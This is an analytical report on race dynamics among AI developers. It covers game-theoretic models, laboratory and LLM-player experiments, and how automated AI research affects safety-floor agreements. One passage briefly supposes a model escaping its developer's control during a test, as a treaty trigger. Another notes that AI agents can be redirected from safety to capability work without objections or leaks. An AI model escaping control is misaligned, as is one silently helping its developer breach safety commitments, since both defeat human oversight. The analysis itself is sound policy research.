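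A rival's unsafe choice was the clearest warning that a player would choose unsafely next. It raised the odds of this by about 80% if the player had just chosen safely. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. When a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, a bigger lead was instead associated with an estimated slight increase in unsafe choices, so on this evidence, leaders who had got ahead by cutting corners did not become more careful.

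These findings are exploratory. In the type of regression the researchers had planned beforehand, neither the rival's last move nor race position quite reached statistical significance. Each choice also depends on the whole history of the race, so the results don't show that one move caused the next.

The experiment's rules may have encouraged laggards to gamble. A setback could hit only a player who won or tied, so a losing player risked nothing by choosing unsafely unless the gamble worked. A real laggard can cause a disaster without winning the race. In the experiment, the setback also harmed only the player it hit, the prize was £2, and the average race lasted about ten rounds.

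Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) ran the same race with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. Humans chose it 56% of the time, and individual people varied far more than repeated runs of most models did.

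Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. In some races the prompt gave each player a personality, such as that of a risk-taking executive. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development from each position.

| Model and prompt | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
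| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people seemed to, but when the prompt made it risk-seeking, it took more risks when it was ahead. In that case, its risk-taking may have put it ahead, because unsafe choices move a player forward faster. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real developers whether leaders or laggards are more careful, since the careless ones may be ahead because they were careless.

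The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They don't report the same test for the models in the table. Changing the personality in the prompt also moved the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than position did. These results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave.

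### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement can also fail because too few developers join. In 1983, the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues defined two conditions for a stable cartel. It is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining.

Scott Barrett applied these conditions to environmental treaties in 1994. He found that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve alone. When it would achieve much more, a country that leaves still benefits from the others' efforts and saves the cost of its own.

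In a simple model with five identical developers, each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to every developer, and a developer that makes *q* units loses *q*²/2. On its own, each would choose one unit. If *k* developers form an agreement and maximize their combined net benefit, each member chooses *k* units.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Total safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
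| 0 | – | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 25 |

If all five join, any of them can raise its earnings from 12.5 to 16.5 by leaving. A member of a group of four can raise its earnings from 9 to 10.5 the same way. A member of a group of three earns 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave, and neither outsider wants to join. The stable agreement therefore has three members and achieves less than a third of the possible increase in safety effort.

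The members could threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone left. A developer that left would then earn 4.5 in each later quarter instead of the 12.5 it would earn if all five stayed. That loss is enough to keep all five in at any discount factor above 1/3. But the remaining four would each earn 9 by continuing without the developer that left and 4.5 by abandoning the agreement, so they would be tempted to continue.

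Benefits reserved for members are more promising. If membership gave each developer benefits worth at least 4, such as shared research or government contracts, nobody would gain by leaving the group of five. In practice the benefits might have to be worth more, because an outsider can also take customers from members that spend more on safety.

Many of the most likely outsiders are Chinese companies, developers of *open-weight* models (which anyone can download and run), or both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates cover different periods, exclude models that companies keep for internal use, and predate most of the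 models released in 2026.

Suppose an outsider has as many research chips as each member, spends nothing on safety, and progresses in proportion to the chips it uses for capabilities. It would catch up with the members after the following times.

| Members' lead | If members hold to half speed | If members keep to a 20% safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |

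A floor therefore lasts much longer than a strict cap when there are outsiders. If the outsider spent 8% of its compute on safety without any agreement, it would need almost five years to close a seven-month gap. Having fewer chips would slow it further. Copying the members' published work could bring it close to the frontier sooner, but wouldn't help it overtake them.

The members may give up on the floor before then. To a developer under pressure, an outsider that spends nothing on safety looks much like a member that has stopped complying, and people in the race experiment tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own. Members could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance how close an outsider may come before they lower the floor. They would then be less likely to abandon it when the first impressive foreign model appears.

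Outsiders can also add to the danger without catching up, because even a weaker open-weight model may help someone carry out a cyberattack. Its developer can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or recall them. If the members reach a dangerous level of capability first and spend three to seven months building defences, they may be ready when open-weight models reach the same level. That is a reason to share the defences with outsiders, even though doing so makes membership less valuable.

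Open-weight models also make it easier to leave the agreement. A member that loses access to the others' shared models can download a free one that is only some months behind, so expulsion hurts it less.

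## What happens when developers disagree about the danger?

In the models of shared catastrophe described above, every developer has the same estimate of the hazard. Real developers form their own estimates, so one may think a minimum safety effort is essential while another thinks it wastes computing power.

### One optimist can be enough

This example uses the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), but the companies now disagree about the constant hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume both companies know the hazard, so this is an illustration and not one of their results.

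| | Company that believes the hazard is 0.4 | Company that believes it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 0.417 | 0.370 |
| It paces while its rival races | 0.294 | 0.270 |

The optimist prefers racing even if it is certain that its rival would pace. The threat of a permanent race doesn't deter it, because it wants that outcome. The worried company would rather both companies pace. But once the optimist races, the worried company expects 0.370 from racing and 0.270 from pacing, so it races too. Even a company that put the hazard at 1.2 would do the same.

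The worried company could try paying the optimist to hold back. The optimist expects a race to raise the value of its business by 4.2%, while the worried company expects a race to lower the value of its own by 7.4%. If the worried company handed over 5% or 6% of its profits for as long as the optimist paced, both would expect to gain. But such payments would give every developer a reason to claim to be an optimist.

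A safety floor can survive more disagreement than a cap on speed, because developers give up less under it. In the quarterly game, a developer that sees little danger might value mutual breach at 2.5 instead of 2, which raises the discount factor it needs to keep to the floor from 0.667 to 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.873, it would comply as long as it valued mutual breach at no more than 2.7.

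Disagreement also does less harm if everyone still thinks an agreement is worthwhile. In Gan's three-company model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8% under one assumption about the danger of full speed, and from 25% to 3.8% under another. Developers holding these two views would expect the rule to reduce the risk by 69 and 21 percentage points, so they might both sign, though the one who sees less danger would accept far less delay.

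### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. A harmful action goes ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks it is a good idea. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and one landowner who thought a few could do little harm did so.

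Suppose that the true hazard is 0.7 and that developers prefer racing if they believe it is below 0.5. Each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even though no developer is biased, the chance that at least one prefers racing rises quickly with the number of developers.

| Developers | Chance that at least one puts the hazard below 0.5 |
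|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The curse applies when everyone means well, their errors are independent, and any one of them can act alone. It also works in reverse when any one party can block something that requires everyone's agreement. If all five developers must sign a worthwhile safety floor, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

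AI developers meet these conditions only in part. They also have selfish motives, which make the problem worse. Their errors are not independent, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. But most people who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build didn't start companies to build it, so frontier developers may lean towards optimism as a group.

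Whether one developer can cause a disaster alone depends on which safety work it skips. Releasing an untested model can be enough. But if five developers contribute equally to shared safety research and one stops, the total falls by only a fifth.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. People can pool their evidence, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic member of the group, or let the group decide. In the example, a majority vote among five developers would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to 3%. American microbiologists decided as a group in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

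A vote works only if the losers accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries deciding on a geoengineering project, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. They think the other four might fairly exclude it. They also concede that lone dissenters have often been right, so deferring to the group can be a mistake. A safety floor reduces that risk, because a developer that thinks the others are too relaxed can do more than the minimum without breaking the agreement.

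### Trusting a rival to stop

A developer may worry less about the hazard itself than about its rival's view of it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the model in which stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh include this worry by supposing that each company is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and that neither knows which the other is. A rational company that saw almost no danger would behave much like the crazy type, so the model also roughly describes optimists.

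With the paper's main numbers (a hazard of 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1) and an average detection lag of two time units, the formulas give three ranges.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither company ever stops, so disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational companies may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Two rational companies are increasingly unlikely to race forever |

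At a 50% chance that the rival is rational, two rational companies race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

Companies need very little trust in each other here because the danger is extreme. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance that the rival will stop makes stopping worth the risk. At a lower hazard of 0.55, the intermediate range disappears, and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the chance that the rival is rational exceeds about 44%. Companies that agree on a lower hazard therefore need more trust in each other.

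Better monitoring can make matters worse unless the improvement is large. If two companies plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting protects it against a rival that never stops, but the companies remain in danger in the meantime. Faster news strengthens the temptation because it shortens the wait. If each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the plan can work when news of a stop takes longer than 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. With a shorter lag, the plan fails, and every equilibrium ends in disaster until the average lag falls below about 0.56. It then becomes worthwhile for a company to stop first and wait for its rival to notice.

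Greater fear can also prolong a race if the danger remains after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh sketch this case and call it a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a company that expects to lose its business anyway has less reason to protect it. A company stops when the growth in its profits from advancing is no more than the increase in the permanent hazard divided by the sum of r and the current hazard. Suppose profits grow at 0.5, the hazard rises by 0.1 per unit of progress and r is 0.1. A company that puts the current hazard at 0.05 stops, because 0.1/0.15 is 0.67, which is more than 0.5. One that puts it at 0.2 continues, because 0.1/0.3 is only 0.33.

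Under a safety floor, a developer may also be tempted to put off raising its safety spending until an inspector confirms that its rivals have raised theirs, even though it could reverse the increase later.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments suggest that people can cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster would be, but not without knowing how much effort would prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

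In some groups the loss was instead a random amount between €10 and €20. In others the number of chips needed was a random number between 100 and 200, and in a third set both were random. Students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution before they chose what to buy, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips pledged | Average chips bought |
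|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Chips needed | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

The payoffs explain the difference. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and each member buys 15, any member who buys fewer causes the disaster and loses €15. Barrett writes elsewhere that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone wants the others to buy it.

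By the same arithmetic, cooperation should return once the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the range was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide, but 40% did when it was 10 wide. Cooperation may be harder still when the probabilities are unknown. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly in that case.

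The chips resemble safety effort more than speed, so the experiments are closer to a minimum safety effort agreement than most of the race models are. If developers knew that spending 20% of their compute on safety would prevent a disaster and 19% would not, fear alone might keep them at 20%, but nobody knows such a threshold. The students also all faced the same stated uncertainty, with only a few euros each at stake, whereas developers hold conflicting beliefs about the danger. In the AI race experiment, participants behaved much the same at the two risk levels the researchers had planned to compare, so people may not respond to danger as precisely as the arithmetic implies.

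### How far apart are the stated beliefs?

Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% that February. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has put it below 0.01%. At the other extreme, Gan takes his 75% from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, and notes that Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The estimates differ partly because Amodei and Musk did not assume that developers would neglect safety.

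Researchers also disagree about the danger. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety.

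The table assumes that each figure is the chance of a disaster over ten years of racing, spread evenly over those years. It applies the cutoffs from the slower-growing and faster-growing markets described earlier.

| Chance over ten years | Hazard per year | Slower profit growth | Faster profit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | Racing only | Racing only |
| 25% | 2.9% | Either | Racing only |
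| 75% | 13.9% | Pacing only | Either |

The conversion is crude, and a bad outcome for humanity would not necessarily end a company's profits. Still, if developers' beliefs vary as widely as those people have stated publicly, they could disagree about whether an agreement is worth having at all.

Some leaders have nonetheless said they would slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so", in an exchange quoted by Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei said he would prefer that too. Nobody was offering such a pause, so neither had to act on his answer.

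### Are the beliefs sincere?

A developer may have reason to understate the danger, since doing so reassures customers and investors and helps it bargain over a safety floor. It may also have reason to exaggerate, because alarm might lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. That doesn't show that the companies' fears are false, since a company can also profit from a sincere warning.

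In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, uncertainty about how many chips the group needed made students' statements less honest. When they knew the number, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, about four in five bought fewer. Students also said they used their proposals to get others to contribute, and many proposed a target below the safest one because they thought it would be more believable.

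Sacrifices are better evidence of what a developer believes. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks when it postponed its pre-training run, which an insincere company would have been less willing to do. Members of a minimum-effort agreement could also ask developers that doubt the danger to risk money on their view. Suppose a developer may halve the share of its chips it uses for safety if it posts a bond of 100, which it forfeits if one of its models causes a serious incident that year. If the freed chips are worth 5 to it, the offer attracts only developers that put the chance of an incident below 5%. The bond would have to cover incidents well short of catastrophe, because nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed the company.

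### Do incidents bring beliefs together?

An incident can make every developer more worried about the danger and still widen their disagreement. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 10% chance that current methods are dangerous and another thinks there is a 60% chance. They agree that a serious incident is three times as likely if the methods are dangerous. After one incident, their estimates rise to 25% and 82%, so the gap between them grows from 50 points to 57. After a second, the estimates are 50% and 93%, and the gap shrinks to 43 points.

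The optimist's own estimate of the danger matters more for the safety floor than the gap between the developers' estimates. If the hazard is 0.9 when the methods are dangerous and 0.3 when they are not, the optimist values a permanent race at 0.426 before any incident, 0.412 after one and 0.390 after two. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the optimist prefers it only after the second incident.

The attack on Hugging Face may help explain why Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported Amodei's call for pacing, but AI's growing role in building its successors may too. A more optimistic developer could see the attack as a security failure that engineers can fix, and would then hardly change its estimate of the danger.

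A warning may also have to be precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed $120 to prevent a disaster, while others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

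| Information | Average contributed | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on how many groups reached $120 was not statistically significant. Only 20% of groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. An AI incident is likely to be much less informative than either warning. It may show that models are dangerous, but developers will hardly learn from it whether they need to spend 20% or 40% of their compute on safety.

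### Triggers agreed in advance

Developers that disagree about the danger may still be able to sign an agreement if they agree on what to do when particular evidence appears. Suppose they set a floor of 10% of compute for safety work, which rises to 25% if a specified event occurs, such as a model escaping its developer's control during a test. An optimist that puts the chance of the event at 10% expects to give up an extra 1.5% of its compute. A worried developer that puts the chance at 60% expects to give up an extra 9%, and gets the higher floor in the cases where it thinks a higher floor matters most.

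Each developer must still find the higher floor worth keeping after the event that triggers it. In the example with two incidents, a trigger set at the first would bind the optimist while it still preferred to race, so it might break its promise. A trigger set at the second would take effect when the optimist had come to prefer restraint. Developers could therefore ask each other, before signing, what evidence would change their minds. The worried developer may think that evidence would come alarmingly late, in which case a modest floor that applies from the start would protect it better than the trigger.

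An explicit trigger also gives members a fixed point to coordinate on, though unlike the students who bought too few chips, they face no automatic penalty for ignoring it. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an intermediate target modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final one. But that target had a definite value, whereas AI developers could argue over whether a model had escaped or had just followed a badly written instruction. They could also avoid the trigger by running fewer of the tests that might set it off, so the agreement would have to specify those tests in advance and let someone else run them.

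## How does automated AI research change the gain from a breach?

Frontier developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This *automated AI research* changes what a developer can gain by dropping below a safety floor. A developer needs only chips and new instructions to switch agents from safety work to capability work, so a breach can start within hours. If agents also speed up AI progress, the breacher gets further in each week that it goes undetected. And if its better systems help to build the next ones, a small head start could grow.

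### What three unseen months are worth

Suppose our developer with 100,000 research chips abandons the 20% floor and moves all 20,000 safety chips to capability work. This increases its capability chips by 25%, from 80,000 to 100,000. The rate of progress probably rises by less than 25%, because the extra chips go to less promising experiments. If it rises with the square root of compute, the developer moves √1.25 times as fast, or about 12% faster. In three months it makes about 102 days' progress instead of 91, which gives it a lead of 11 days.

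Suppose automation has made every developer three times as fast. The breacher still ends the three months 11 days ahead, but in those 11 days developers make as much progress as they do in 32 days today. The breach is worth about the same as before if customers pay for having the best model a little earlier, but about three times as much if they pay for how much better the model is.

The square root is only an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a larger effect. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves roughly two thirds for compute. If progress is proportional to research effort,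 the exponent on compute is about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

| Exponent on compute | Gain in speed | Lead after three months, in days of today's progress | The same at three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 11 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 16% | 15 | 44 |
| 1 | 25% | 23 | 68 |

The exponent would be low if researchers' time were the main constraint, and close to 1 if compute were. Economists have tried to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

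A real breach might free fewer chips. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. A developer that moved all of that compute to capabilities work would have 6.4% more for it, and after three months would lead by only three days. A floor near 6% would therefore give developers little reason to breach it, but it would also change little. A 20% floor would require more than three times Anthropic's share. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% understates its safety effort.

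### From safety to capabilities in hours

When people did nearly all the research, a developer that wanted to shift effort from safety to capabilities had to reassign researchers. They needed time to learn the new project, and some might have objected or told someone outside. A developer can reassign AI agents by changing their instructions, with no delay for learning, no objections and no leaks.

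OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can reallocate compute. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, because researchers found other uses for the chips. This shift was between models, but shifting chips from safety to capabilities would have been no harder.

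Quick moves also make it easier to breach the floor between inspections. Anthropic's 6% figure covers a single week and doesn't measure the weeks before or after it. To detect a breach between inspections, members would need continuous records of how each chip was used.

Automated research can also help rivals respond faster. In the earlier example, rivals took six months to discover a breach and another six to reassign their chips, a total delay too long for the floor to hold at a discount factor of 0.873. If they could redirect their agents within days, only the six months of discovery would remain, and the floor would hold. Large training runs would still tie up some of their chips.

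Human attention is harder to move. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that an internal Anthropic study from October 2026 found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported in June that human code review was the constraint. If reviewers are scarcer than chips, a developer may gain more by leaving 20% of its chips on safety and moving its best reviewers to capabilities. Chip records wouldn't show that its compliance was only nominal.

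### How far automation has gone

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

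Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, according to IT之家. Claude studied how much AI contributed to them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's assessment of its own work, made with its own models. AI may also lead a task without doing it faster or better.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a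 person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's October study found that agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But those hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). In some teams, just reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week.

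The gain from a breach depends more directly on the pace of progress than on any of these figures. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of that pace. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes a later study by METR, which worked with Anthropic between August and October and had access to compute figures, test results from unpublished models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

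At that pace, three unseen months would yield a lead worth about 20 days of progress at the old speed, or 16 to 30 days across the interval. METR warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The threefold pace in the example is further off. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predictions, gave 8%.

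### Cheating while the gains are high

In the quarterly game, a lone breacher gains 2. If faster progress tripled only that gain, to 6, the discount factor needed to sustain the floor would rise from 0.667 to 0.857. With a discount factor of 0.873, the floor would then hold with a detection lag of one quarter but not two. But if every payoff tripled, the threshold would stay at 0.667, because the later losses would grow in proportion to the gain. The effect of faster progress therefore depends heavily on whether the high gains are temporary.

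*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) analyses the temporary case. Demand varies randomly from period to period, and the firms in a cartel see it before setting their prices. As with the demand peaks described earlier, a boom raises the gain from cheating but not the later punishment.

Suppose five firms each earn 10 in an ordinary period, and a firm that cheats takes the whole market. It earns 50, a gain of 40. If the punishment costs it 60, the agreement holds. But if a boom doubles each firm's profit to 20, a cheating firm gains 80 and the agreement fails. The firms can save the agreement by lowering their price until each earns 15, which reduces the gain from cheating to 60, no more than the punishment.

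Rotemberg and Saloner note in their working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) that price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s came when demand was high. In Green and Porter's model, price wars instead start when hidden falls in demand look like cheating. A safety floor could face both problems, since developers can see when a breakthrough is near but not how their rivals are responding.

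Members of a safety floor could copy the cartel's remedy. At a discount factor of 0.873, the agreement holds if the one-off gain from a breach is at most 6.9. Breaking a 20% floor might gain a developer 10 in an unusually promising quarter. If the gain is proportional to the chips freed, members could preserve the agreement by lowering the floor to 13% for that quarter. But they would then do the least safety work when capabilities were advancing fastest. Requiring a larger deposit for those quarters would be a safer way to reduce the temptation to breach.

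Automation could easily produce such a boom. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI made one of them require almost no compute, efficiency would double and then stall until someone improved the other. A developer could gain a lot by cheating during the spurt, but would expect ordinary profits afterwards.

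Lasting growth has the opposite effect, because it makes future cooperation more valuable. If every payoff also grew by 10% a quarter, a discount factor of 0.873 would work like one of 0.96. The floor would then hold even with the tripled gain and a lag of three quarters. This assumes that the rivalry continues and that no developer expects a lead to end it.

Growth can also attract new competitors. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) finds that a cartel is easier to sustain before the newcomer arrives than afterwards if it uses the most effective punishments, but not if it uses grim triggers. Developers that rely on a grim trigger could therefore find the floor harder to sustain as soon as they expect a new rival, even before it has trained a model.

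### When a head start grows

A lead need not widen when AI speeds up its own development. Suppose each developer's speed depends on how capable its own systems already are. The breacher then follows the same path as its rival but 12% faster, so after 91 days it is where the rival will be on day 102. Its lead is 11 days whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. If both then divide their compute in the same way, the rival keeps reaching each level of capability 11 days later.

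What compounding changes is how much progress fits into those 11 days. The table gives the breacher's lead in days of today's progress.

| Pace of progress | At the end of the three-month breach | One year after it began | Two years after it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Steady | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Doubles every year | 13 | 22 | 43 |

Compounding makes little difference over a detection lag of a few months unless it is extremely fast. If the pace of progress doubled every month, the lead at the end of the breach would equal about 97 days of progress at today's pace. At slower rates, compounding matters mainly to a developer that cares about the capability gap a year or two later. The lead in calendar time could also grow if the better model earned money to buy more chips, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their fuller model.

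A better model speeds up research only after a further delay, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as a separate quantity. If a developer needs six months to finish a model and start using it in its own research, a three-month breach ends before any gain can compound.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI can keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calculation, it can if

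return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in research effort. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The factor of 6.5 converts algorithmic improvements into index points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The condition is then met if one more index point makes research at least 15% more productive.

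The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in a model's capability score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

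Other published estimates of progress in algorithms change the threshold considerably.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But if AI really made the staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row. The threshold also assumes that research effort triples each year. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Effort may therefore now be growing faster, which would lower the return.

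### Cheaper safety work and faster audits

Automation also reduces the compute needed for a given amount of safety work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, though it says nobody can assume that safety will keep up with capabilities. If agents tripled the amount of safety work each chip could do, a developer could do today's safety work with 7% of its chips instead of 20%. If the agreed minimum fell to 7%, ignoring it for three months would give the developer a lead of only three days. But if capabilities also advanced three times as fast, developers would probably need three times as much safety work, which would still take 20% of their chips.

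Automated research can make an agreement harder to sustain even if it speeds up capabilities and safety equally. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers prefer pacing together only if the hazard exceeds 0.5. If full speed and the speed of safety both triple, the gap between them also triples. Developers then give up more growth for each year of restraint, so the hazard must exceed 1.5 before they prefer pacing. Safety would have to advance five times as fast as before to bring that threshold back to 0.5. A faster race would probably also raise the hazard, since the gap between capabilities and safety would widen more quickly.

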